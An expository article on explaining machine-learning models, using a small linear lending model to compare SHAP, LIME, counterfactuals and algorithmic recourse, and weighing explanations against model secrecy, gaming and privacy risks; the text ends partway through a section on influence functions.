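# Actionable and gradated explanations of machine-learning models, and how to balance them against model secrecy

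## Explanations, who receives them and why models are kept secret

An explanation of a machine-learning model is information about how the model works or why it gave a particular output. Lenders use such models to decide on credit, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The people affected often cannot tell how the model works, and in many cases neither can the people who built it.

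Suppose a lender refuses a loan and tells the applicant that her debt was too high for her income. The applicant, who is the decision subject (the person the decision is about), wants to know how much debt she would have to repay to get the loan. The lender's engineer wants to know whether the model weighs debt sensibly or someone entered the figure incorrectly. A rival lender who has posed as an applicant combines the explanation with fifty others to start working out the model's formula.

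Writers broadly agree that these readers need different explanations. The textbook chapter *Explainability*, last updated in 2024, distinguishes the needs of developers, fairness auditors, judges and defendants, and cites a 2020 study in which debugging was by far the most common use of explanations. In *What goes into an explanation?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations that their own staff, the people affected and outside auditors may each need a different level of detail. According to the ICO, the person affected can use an explanation to dispute reasoning that looks flawed, or to change her behaviour if the reasoning looks sound.

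An explanation is actionable when it lets its recipient take a specific, feasible step that they would not otherwise have taken. It is gradated when the model's owner offers it at several levels of detail and chooses the level according to the recipient's need, expertise or right of access.

### A small lending model

A trained model is a function whose exact form comes from data. A programmer chooses the general shape, and a training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside it, the weights, until the outputs fit past cases. For a lender the past cases are old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A large neural network can have many millions of weights. The lending model that serves as the example throughout has three, plus a constant. With all amounts in thousands, it computes

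score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.3 × savings − 10

and the lender approves any applicant who scores at least 0. The applicant in the example has an income of 30, debt of 12 and savings of 5. Her score is 15 − 9.6 + 1.5 − 10 = −3.1, so the lender refuses her.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. Here it is the flat plane containing every combination of income, debt and savings that scores exactly 0. If the applicant's debt and savings stay the same, she reaches the boundary at an income of 36.2. A neural network's boundary can curve in ways that are impossible to draw, which is why most explanation methods exist.

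Even so, small formulas of this kind are used in practice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points to hundreds of scoring systems that physicians have developed, which add or subtract points for each of a few facts about a patient.

### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on one prediction. The simplest kind is the input gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input rises. For the lending model, the gradient is the same for every applicant and equals the model's weights: 0.5 for income, −0.8 for debt and 0.3 for savings. Copying a model is known as model extraction, and *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how little it can take, since one gradient reveals every weight of a linear model.

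*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which explains a prediction by dividing the difference between it and the average prediction among the features. Using a method from cooperative game theory, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one such division meets three conditions: the shares and the average prediction add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

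For a linear model with independent inputs, the calculation simplifies to the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40, debt of 10 and savings of 10, and therefore a score of 5.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 0.5 | −5.0 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
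| Savings | 5 | 10 | 0.3 | −1.5 |

The three SHAP values sum to −8.1, which is the distance from 5 down to −3.1, and income accounts for most of that drop. Debt matters most according to the gradient, since a thousand less debt raises the score by 0.8 and a thousand more income raises it by only 0.5. Both are correct, because SHAP measures how this applicant differs from the average one, while the gradient measures what a small change would do. An applicant with debt of exactly 10 would get a SHAP value of zero for debt, even though repaying a thousand of it would still raise her score more than earning a thousand more.

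LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains the outputs of models that one can query but not read. It makes many altered copies of an input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. One demonstration used a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. That finding is very useful to an engineer but gives someone whose message was misclassified very little to act on.

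A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got the loan if he earned £45,000. For the applicant with the score of −3.1, an income of 36.2, a debt of 8.125 or savings of about 15.3 would each be enough to change the decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several such alternatives, because the person may be unable to make the numerically smallest change. A set of changes counts as recourse only if the applicant can make them.

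A rule states conditions that guarantee an outcome. In the lending model, for example, the lender refuses everyone with an income of at most 30, debt of at least 12 and savings of at most 15. The highest possible score within those limits is −0.1, so the rule has no exceptions. The applicant learns from it that saving another 10 would not be enough on its own.

Finally, a whole-model description lays out the entire computation. For the lending model, this is the formula. Rudin gives another that fits in a few lines. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts no arrest. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that a simple model is its own best explanation. For a complicated model, engineers sometimes train a small, readable model to imitate it and read that instead,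 but the imitation may not describe the original accurately.

### Why an explanation can be false of the model

An explanation is faithful when it is true of the computation the model performed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing sentences about a model's decision, with no guarantee that any of them is true. Jacovi and Goldberg add that asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness, since anyone who could judge it would already understand the model. They suggest that the worst case may be one where a judge reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score.

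The trouble usually comes from approximation. If a readable imitation agrees with the original model on 90% of cases, Rudin argues, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the reader does not know which ones. Closer agreement does not fully solve this, because two models can produce the same outputs from different variables. Rudin gives the example of predicting re-arrest. In the data she has worked with, criminal history and age correlate with race, so an imitation could use race to predict a model's outputs quite well, although the model never uses race. The lending model could be misexplained in a similar way. If most applicants with small savings also rent their homes, the explanation "the lender refuses renters" might match a large share of the decisions. But the formula has no input for housing, so buying a home would not in itself improve an applicant's chances.

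Researchers disagree about what to do about this. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is out of reach, since an approximation loses information by definition, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. Rudin would rather abandon approximations where the stakes are high and use models that people can read. She argues that on structured data with meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. For example, the few lines on re-arrest quoted above are about as accurate, on data from one Florida county, as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that takes more than 130 factors. Her argument seems strong for lending, where the data are of this kind, and weaker for images or text. But if a lender's model is its own explanation, the lender can't explain it fully and also keep it secret.

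Two sets of theorems add to the doubts about feature attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for moderately rich classes of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. They advise first settling what the reader wants to do, after which querying the model many times may work better. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. For example, income and savings usually rise together, so if a lender retrained its model, weight could shift from one to the other. The same applicant could then get a quite different explanation, even though the model's decisions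 had hardly changed.

### Why owners keep models secret

Milli and colleagues give three reasons a company might want to hide its model: it has competitive value, people may game it once they know it, and it may leak sensitive information about its training data. Wachter and colleagues, writing about European law, list much the same reasons.

Competition is the most obvious of these reasons. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that are proprietary. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS is merely proprietary, and people could understand it if its owner released it. The same is true of the lending model, whose commercial value consists of four numbers. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers had a rule that fits on a card, and Rudin thinks only policy can overcome this obstacle.

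Gaming means changing the inputs without changing what they are supposed to measure. If the applicant knew the formula, she could borrow 10.4 from a relative for a week and leave the debt off the form. Her savings would appear to be 15.4 and her score would be 0.02, so the lender would approve her even though she was no more likely to repay than before. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) notes that Fair Isaac, the American credit-scoring company, keeps its exact formula secret to make gaming harder.

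*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), now titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), describes an experiment on how much disclosing a decision rule reduces a model's predictive performance. The researchers built a phone app for 1,557 people in Kenya that imitated digital credit products, which score borrowers by how they use their phones. They paid participants if the app classified them as, say, high earners, and varied how much they told them about the decision rule. Disclosure cut the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, but by about 8% for a model that took into account how hard each behaviour is to fake. For instance, sending more texts is easier than getting other people to call. Disclosure would probably reduce performance less for a lender that checks incomes against payslips than for one that counts text messages,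 though the experiment did not test this.

Rudin answers the gaming argument by saying that a model open to gaming is badly designed, and that raising one's credit score ought to require becoming more creditworthy. Wang and colleagues reach a related result with a mathematical model of hiring. In it, a firm judges candidates by two features, one that makes workers more productive and one that only correlates with talent and takes almost no effort to fake. When the firm publishes its rule, everyone fakes the second feature, it stops being informative, and able candidates have to invest in the first. Under a broad set of conditions the firm ends up better off, but the candidates often do not, because they have to make the investment. The result is theoretical and depends on there being a feature worth investing in, but it shows that fear of gaming is not a sufficient argument for secrecy.

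Unlike the other reasons for secrecy, the privacy of training data protects third parties. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model belongs to a lender, a positive answer would reveal that the person had once taken out a loan there. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found that gradient-based attributions can leak a significant amount of this information, because they partly reveal where the decision boundary lies around an input. A review, *SoK* (2026), reports that some refinements of the raw gradient generally leak less, and that a readable imitation of a whole model can be more vulnerable to the attack than the original. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and Lautraite, 2026) reports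 successful attacks that used only a collection of counterfactuals, without access to the model.

An explanation that is harmless in one of these respects can still do serious harm in another. For example, the lending model's gradient is the same for every applicant, so comparing gradients cannot reveal who was in the training data, but a competitor can learn all three weights from a single gradient.

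### Three questions

The applicant's case raises the questions of who can act on a given explanation, how much the explanation reveals about the model, and whether it stays correct when something else in the system fails.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey of research topics, Richard Mallah had already asked how much a system should report to keep its human operator informed without overwhelming them. He expected the answer to vary with the application. He also warned that transparency may weaken security by making a system easier to game.

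The question about failures arises because a model is usually one part of a larger system. Suppose a document reader extracts figures from payslips and passes them to the lending model, and it misreads the applicant's income of 38 as 30. The model computes a score of −3.1, and an explanation that attributes the rejection to low income is faithful to that computation. With the correct income, she would have scored 0.9, and the lender should have approved her.

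## Explanations that tell a person what to change

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant can look for an error in the data, contest the decision, or change her circumstances and apply again. Wachter and colleagues similarly distinguished between understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a better one next time. They suggested judging an explanation's content by the action it should support.

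To find an error, the applicant needs to see the inputs. If the document reader has recorded her income of 38 as 30, she will probably notice as soon as the lender shows her the three figures it used, even without seeing the formula. To contest the decision, she needs to know which facts counted against her and why the lender thinks they bear on repayment. To get a different decision, she needs to know what she can change and by how much.

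An explanation can serve one of these purposes but not the others. "With a debt of 8.125 you would have got the loan" is exact advice about debt but does not mention income. The applicant whose payslip was misread might repay 3,875 to get a loan she should have had anyway.

### The recourse problem

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search for a useful change into an optimisation problem. They describe a person by a list of features x, and look for a change a that solves the following:

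minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here f is the model, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. The solution, if one exists, is the easiest change that gets her approved. If there is no solution, she has no recourse from this model.

The applicant in the running example needs 3.1 more points. If she can change her income, debt and savings, and changing any of them by a thousand takes the same effort, the easiest solution is to cut debt by 3.875 thousand, because debt has the largest weight. Raising income by 6.2 thousand or savings by about 10.3 thousand would also be enough.

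The best change depends on how hard each one is for her. Cutting debt remains the easiest option as long as repaying a thousand is less than 1.6 times as hard as earning a thousand more, because 1.6 is the ratio of the two weights. If it is twice as hard, she should raise her income instead. If difficulty grows with the square of each change, several small changes are easier than one large one, and she should earn about 1.6 more, repay about 2.5 and save about 1.

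Someone has to decide how much each change counts, usually using data about other people. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by how much the feature typically varies in the data. If incomes typically vary by 10 and debts by only 2, then 6.2 of income is a smaller change by this measure than 3.875 of debt. Ustun and colleagues used percentiles, so that moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income counts the same as an equal move in savings. In one version, moves near the top count for more, since going from the 90th to the 95th percentile is harder. None of these measures captures how hard a change would be for this particular applicant, which somebody would have to ask her.

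The set A(x) of allowed changes can matter even more than the costs. It allows no change to an immutable feature, such as age. If the applicant has a fixed salary, income is immutable for her too, and she can change only her debt and savings. Other features can change in only one direction. Suppose the formula also gave a point for each full year since the last missed payment, and that her total was still −3.1. Waiting would get her the loan after four years, but she could not make the count rise faster.

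Whether a person has recourse depends on the limits set on the size of changes. For example, a pensioner with a fixed income of 15, a debt of 2 and no savings scores −4.1. Clearing the debt would raise her score to −2.5, and she would then need savings of about 8.3. If the lender assumes that she could never save more than 5, it will calculate that she has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues recommend setting such limits loosely, then checking how difficult the changes would be to identify recourse that is unrealistic in practice.

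### From counterfactuals to actions

Wachter and colleagues did not limit their method to changes that people can make, so it might produce the explanation that an applicant would have got a loan if she were younger. Finding only changes of that kind would not prove that she had no recourse, because a feasible change might still exist.

Ustun and colleagues solved this problem for linear models by writing it as an integer program, a type of optimisation that can handle whole-number and yes-or-no conditions. The recommended change might be to go from five credit cards to three, but never to half a card. In their experiments, a standard solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest change or prove that none existed. They ran the solver repeatedly, excluding each combination of features already found, to produce a list of alternatives they call a flipset.

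They also used the method to audit whole models. Using data on 30,000 credit card holders, they trained several models with increasing pressure to use few features. The error rate hardly changed, but while the least constrained models gave everyone recourse, the most constrained ones left some people with none. Among people who still had recourse, the change required at the median rose from moving some feature by at least 20 percentiles to moving one by at least 39. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested that the developer replace it with one that records recent defaults.

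In a second audit, on a different dataset, Ustun and colleagues simulated a lender with few young customers in its records. They trained one model on everybody and another without people under 35. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this difference.

The method proves that a change works in the model, but the change may not be sensible advice. One of the paper's flipsets, for a 28-year-old, includes raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

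### When one change causes another

In practice, features are connected, but the calculations so far treat them as independent. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argued in *Algorithmic Recourse* that actions taken directly from a counterfactual can therefore require more effort than necessary, or may not work at all.

For instance, the applicant might use savings to repay the 3.875 thousand of debt. Each thousand repaid then adds 0.8 points to her score by lowering her debt but removes 0.3 by lowering her savings. The net gain is 0.5, so she would have to repay 6.2 thousand, and she has only 5 thousand in savings. If she spends all of it on the debt, her score rises to −0.6 and the lender refuses her again, although she has repaid more than the counterfactual specified.

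Karimi and colleagues replace independent changes to features with interventions in a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on other features and on unrecorded circumstances. They look for the easiest set of interventions that, once their effects on other features are included, gets the person a favourable decision.

Suppose that savings equal a fifth of income plus a personal amount u. The calculation first finds u from the applicant's income of 30 and savings of 5, which gives −1. It then sets income to a new value, keeps u fixed, and computes the resulting savings. Each extra thousand of income now adds 0.56 points instead of 0.5, because some of it goes into savings, so she needs a rise of about 5.54 instead of 6.2. Her savings would grow to about 6.1 without any separate effort.

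The weak point is the causal model. According to *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022), the exact calculation assumes known equations that can be run backwards, unrecorded influences that add to each feature, and no hidden common causes. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), notes that researchers can try to learn the equations from data if they assume there are no hidden common causes, which is sometimes unrealistic. It describes an approach that bounds the expected effect of an action instead.

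A lender can still get some of the benefit without a full causal model. Some connections are arithmetic. For example, money used to repay a debt is no longer in the savings account. Other connections, such as how much of a pay rise somebody will save, depend on behaviour that the lender would have to guess or could ask the applicant about.

### People with no available recourse

A method that searches for the best change may fail to detect when no change would work. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats detection as a separate task. Its procedure lists every combination of features that a person could reach, called the reachable set, and queries the model on each one. If every combination leads to a refusal, the model's prediction for that person is fixed. The procedure works for any type of model, as long as the features take a limited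 number of values.

A simple example has two yes-or-no features: whether a person has applied before and whether she is at least 60. Each can change from no to yes but never back. In the example data, the most accurate possible classifier refuses the 42 people for whom both are true, including 15 who repaid, and nothing they do can change the decision.

The researchers then tested models on three public datasets from consumer finance. They imposed only indisputable restrictions, such as that people do not get younger. With logistic regression, a standard linear method, between 7.4% and 22.2% of refused people had no recourse. The share can depend heavily on the type of model. On the largest dataset, with about 120,000 people, it was 15.6% for logistic regression and 0.2% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Real people face more restrictions than these, so the true shares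 are probably higher.

Existing methods often recommended impossible changes, which hid the fact that some people had no recourse. DiCE, a widely available tool for generating counterfactuals, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people whom one model refused on a home-equity credit dataset. Many of the violations involved several features at once, such as a longer account history without a matching increase in age. Enforcing only simple restrictions on single features made it seem that about 99% of refused people on that dataset had recourse under logistic regression, when 22.2% had none.

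Fixed predictions are sometimes desirable. Kothari and colleagues point out that people should not be able to change a content-moderation model's decisions by altering superficial features. In lending, however, fixed refusals can perpetuate themselves, because a person who never gets a loan cannot produce the repayment record that might show the model was wrong.

### Why attribution scores can mislead applicants

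Many lenders explain refusals by listing the features with the largest attribution scores. SHAP scores don't account for which features the applicant can change. In the running example, income has the highest score, so if the applicant's salary is fixed, she can do nothing about the main reason given for the refusal. Debt, the feature that would need the smallest change to reverse the refusal, gets less than a third of income's score.

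*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measured how often this happens. It used the same three datasets as Kothari and colleagues and listed up to four features for each refused person, the number the American consumer finance regulator recommends. It calls a feature responsive if changing it, along with anything that necessarily changes with it, can lead to approval. The results for logistic regression were as follows.

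| | Home-equity credit | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused people with no recourse | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Recourse by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Recourse only by changing several | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| SHAP lists with no responsive feature | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
| LIME lists with no responsive feature | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

SHAP's 77.3% failure rate on the home-equity credit data overstates how badly it performs. For 59% of the people refused credit, changing any single feature would not have changed the decision, so every list would have failed this test. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed a responsive feature for a little over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. On the German data, most people could have changed the decision by changing one feature, but SHAP listed no responsive feature for anyone.

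On the home-equity data, removing immutable features from SHAP lists reduced the share of lists without a responsive feature only from 77.3% to 70.3%. A feature that people can change in principle may still make no difference to the decision in a particular case.

Cheon and colleagues propose instead ranking features by a responsiveness score, which is the share of feasible changes to a feature that lead to approval. In one of their examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. She would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0.

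Suppose the applicant in the running example can reduce her debt to any value between 0 and 12. The lender approves her if her debt is 8.125 or less, so the responsiveness of debt is about 0.68. If her income could rise to at most 40, income would score 0.38. If it could rise to 60, it would score 0.79 and rank above debt. The ranking therefore depends on the same judgements about what is feasible as the recourse problem does. The basic score also does not account for effort.

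Naming a responsive feature is poor advice without saying how much to change it and in which direction. In a test with boosted trees, a method that can produce very irregular decision boundaries, Cheon and colleagues found a person who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan by changing her income, but only if she lowered it by at least 581. If she were told only that her income was a reason for the refusal, she would naturally try to earn more, which would not get her the loan.

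For people who can't change their predictions through their own actions, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. This would prevent false hope, but such people may still want to correct an error or contest the decision. It seems better to give them the inputs and the reasons, and to tell them that no change they could make would alter the result.

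### What people prefer

A counterfactual gives an applicant a target, and a directive explanation also suggests an action for reaching it. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) tested whether people prefer directive explanations. They recruited 70 people on Amazon's crowdworking platform and excluded 16 whose written answers suggested they were not paying attention. The remaining 54 acted as loan officers in 15 scenarios, ranking three explanations they might give to a customer. One explanation stated only the target, such as an income above $42,000. Another added a general action, such as reducing total debt, and the third added a specific one, such as paying off a car loan.

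Of the 810 first choices, 49% were for the specific action, 26% for the general one and 25% for the target alone. Preferences varied by person and by scenario. In one scenario, a lender had refused a man because of his income, and the directive explanations suggested a promotion, a new job or a second job. Several participants found this "condescending". The researchers had taken their suggestions from ordinary financial advice websites, so people may resent such advice in a refusal letter even if they would accept it when they looked for it themselves. When the researchers extended the work to decisions about employee satisfaction, they again found a preference for directive explanations that depended on individual and social factors.

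Some of the same researchers later tried to measure actionability more precisely in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024). They call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They wrote seven statements for people to rate, including statements about whether the information is clear, whether it helps correct misunderstandings, and whether it points to at least one feasible action. In their study, 165 people evaluated explanations of predictions about loan approval and employee resignation. One group compared pairs of explanations, and the other rated single explanations using the seven statements.

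In the direct comparisons, people found directive explanations the most actionable, then counterfactuals, then descriptions of a typical case. The detailed ratings showed a smaller gap. For loans, directive explanations and counterfactuals did not differ significantly on five of the seven statements, including the one about a feasible action. Directive explanations did better at breaking an action into steps and at conveying the reasons for the decision. For employees, they did better only at breaking an action into steps. One participant said that an average person would already know how to improve a credit score.

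These studies do not show that directive explanations get more people approved. The participants were loan officers, supervisors or applicants in imaginary cases, and none of them had a real refusal to overturn. Singh, Miller and colleagues state that they measured perceived actionability and leave actual behaviour to later work. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) make the related complaint that the field has mostly studied the users of AI systems instead of the people the decisions affect. Drawing on theories of justice, they propose that actionability is a primary need of these people.

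*Credit where credit is due* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, tests several ways of explaining algorithm-assisted credit decisions and discusses how easily consumers notice errors. This matters for the applicant with the misread payslip, because a list of steps towards a higher income will not help her if it distracts her from the lender's mistake about her income.

### Objections to counterfactual advice

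*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies several assumptions behind explanations that highlight particular features, whether as reasons for a refusal or as changes to make. Such explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to a real action, and that the distribution of the training data is enough to compare a change in one feature with a change in another. They also assume that features matter only to the decision at hand, although an applicant who takes a second job to qualify for a loan may harm her health or family life. Finally, they assume that the model stays the same over time, gives only two outcomes, and responds to each feature in a consistent direction.

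Later methods deal with some of these assumptions. Causal recourse addresses the link between features and actions, and Cheon and colleagues' method can detect features with inconsistent effects. Keeping explanations current is a separate problem, since retraining can invalidate advice that was correct when the lender gave it. Comparing the effort that different changes require is harder to fix. Barocas and colleagues describe a paradox in how these explanations try to respect autonomy. To choose changes that suit the applicant, a lender would have to learn much more about her life or decide for her what she can manage. Kothari and colleagues suggest letting people state their own restrictions in plain language, which makes the advice more relevant but also gives the lender more personal information.

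Barocas and colleagues also object that the lender gains unchecked power, since it chooses which features to highlight. It could pick, from many valid counterfactuals, one that helps it sell another of its products. Offering several counterfactuals reduces this problem, but each additional one makes the model harder to keep secret.

Another objection is that recourse can make the model less accurate. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a model's expected error on applicants before and after they respond to advice. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) explains that the error can rise because a model is least certain about people near the decision boundary, and counterfactual advice moves people there.

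For example, suppose that 35% of applicants who score −3.1 would repay, and 50% of those who score 0. When the lender refuses the applicant at −3.1, it has a 35% chance of being wrong. If she then reduces her debt and becomes as reliable as others who score 0, the lender approves her and has a 50% chance of being wrong. Accuracy falls even though she acted honestly and became more likely to repay. If she had only hidden the debt, her chance of repaying would have stayed at 35%, and the lender would have had a 65% chance of being wrong.

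The result is sound, but accuracy is not the same as profit or welfare. If the lender has set the boundary where a loan just breaks even, approving people who reach it by becoming more likely to repay costs the lender nothing on average, and those people get their loans. Total defaults will rise, partly because there are more loans. Fokkema regards this as harmful to both lenders and applicants, which seems right for the applicants who default but not for those who repay. The case against recourse is much stronger when people change their features without becoming more likely to repay.

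The lender's response could also harm applicants. According to Fokkema, its best strategy is to make approval harder, so that only people it would have accepted anyway can reach the new boundary. For example, if the lender expects applicants to add up to 3 points after receiving advice, it could raise the required score from 0 to 3. Its decisions would be as accurate as before, but an applicant who previously qualified with a score of 0 would have to gain 3 more points. Altmeyer's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (2026), studies what happens when recourse is put into practice. It likewise finds that minimising each individual's effort neglects hidden burdens on others, and it rejects the idea that "first come, first serve" is the best policy for offering recourse.

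It therefore matters a lot whether the recommended change is a real improvement. Solving the recourse problem finds the easiest change, and faking a figure is often easier than improving it. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring the incentive to game the model by solving the problem twice, once with only the features that affect creditworthiness, such as income, and once with features that are easy to manipulate, such as a social media presence. If the second solution is much easier, the model rewards gaming. Using immutable features instead would make the model harder to game, but those features leave people without recourse. For the lending model, a better answer is probably to verify debts and savings, so that the easiest way to change the reported figures is to change the actual amounts.

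Finally, advice can be correct, feasible and honest, and still come from a rule that nobody should be using. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot understand, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people understand without seeing why they should hold. Explanation methods address inscrutability. The applicant who would get a loan by earning 581 less a month is told clearly what the model requires, but the explanation gives her no reason to think the requirement is justified.

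People usually judge such a rule by intuition, and would reject this one. Selbst and Barocas think intuition works for obviously good and obviously bad rules, but note that machine learning is valuable partly because it finds real patterns that nobody expected. A strange rule may be a discovery or an accident of the data, and a description of the model isn't enough to tell which. They propose that developers document how they built the model, including the alternatives they considered and the constraints they worked under. Applicants who want to contest the rule may need these records more than a counterfactual, though those who only want the loan can manage without them.

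## Explanations that help developers fix a model

Recourse advice covers what an applicant can change while the model stays fixed. The lender's developers can change the model itself by correcting the training data, retraining, or editing the weights, or they can stop using it for some applicants. Any of these steps affects many people, so developers need to know about causes that recur across many cases. Knowing that a debt of 12 led to one refusal does not help them much. If they found that several hundred applicants who were refused because of student loans had later repaid loans from other lenders, that would suggest that the debt figure mixes two kinds of debt with different risks. The developers could then record student loans separately and retrain.

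Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that engineers may deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. But the clinicians or road-safety managers who receive the list want to know how the prediction would change after a feasible intervention, and whether the data are reliable in all conditions. Paterakis and colleagues also object that most methods explain a model's outputs and neglect the data, the set-up of the analysis and the learning process. Developers make many of their repairs at those stages.

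### A definition based on action

Interpretability research tries to explain how models work, often by studying the inside of a neural network. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging this research by what people do with the results. They call work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, so an analysis that leads only to more analysis doesn't qualify. An action is a decision that someone would not have made without the insight.

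They grade work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. For the lending model, "the score depends heavily on debt" is low on both scales. "Record student loans separately and retrain" is concrete, and a trial on later applicants would validate it if it found fewer wrong refusals and no increase in defaults.

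Research that ranks low on both scales at first can still prove useful later. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model act like a memory that stores values under keys. They recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to build and test methods for editing what a model has stored.

Orgad and colleagues also describe how different groups use explanations and what each group needs. Developers and researchers curate training data and add or remove behaviours, so they need analysis of individual data points and methods for changing behaviour. Engineers who deploy a model in one application need explanations of its errors there. Doctors and other specialists check a model's reasoning against their own knowledge, so they need explanations in the terms of their field. End users decide whether to trust or override an output, and policymakers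 and auditors need summaries of the whole system. These groups depend on one another. For example, a clinician who complains about an unreliable explanation may have found a failure that the engineers missed.

Several barriers keep research from reaching these people. Conferences accept papers for new methods alone, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next word, and do not compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. The tools require specialist knowledge, and most also require access to weights that the owners of leading models keep secret. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This does not mean that a fifth of the papers were useless, since one reviewer's objection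 was enough to count. But the share in the field as a whole could well be higher, because these papers were submitted to a workshop on this very theme.

Orgad and colleagues answer three objections. David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. They agree, and want the field to track actionability without demanding it of every paper. This only partly answers the objection, because researchers will shift their effort towards whatever reviewers reward. Others argue that safety is the only proper goal, and that insights which improve performance may also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that covers both safety and performance, which is more a difference of aims than a rebuttal. The last objection is that interpretability may not work better than the alternatives.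 They concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that it does, and recommend comparing every method with standard ones such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset).

### Tracing errors to training examples

One way to repair a model is to find the data that misled it. A developer could remove each training example in turn, retrain, and see whether a particular error shrinks, but this would take as many retrainings as there are examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The inputs are the trained model, its training data and a prediction that went wrong. The output is a number for each training example z:

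change in error if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts ∇L(z) into a change in the weights. The gradient ∇L(test) converts that change into a change in the error on the test case.

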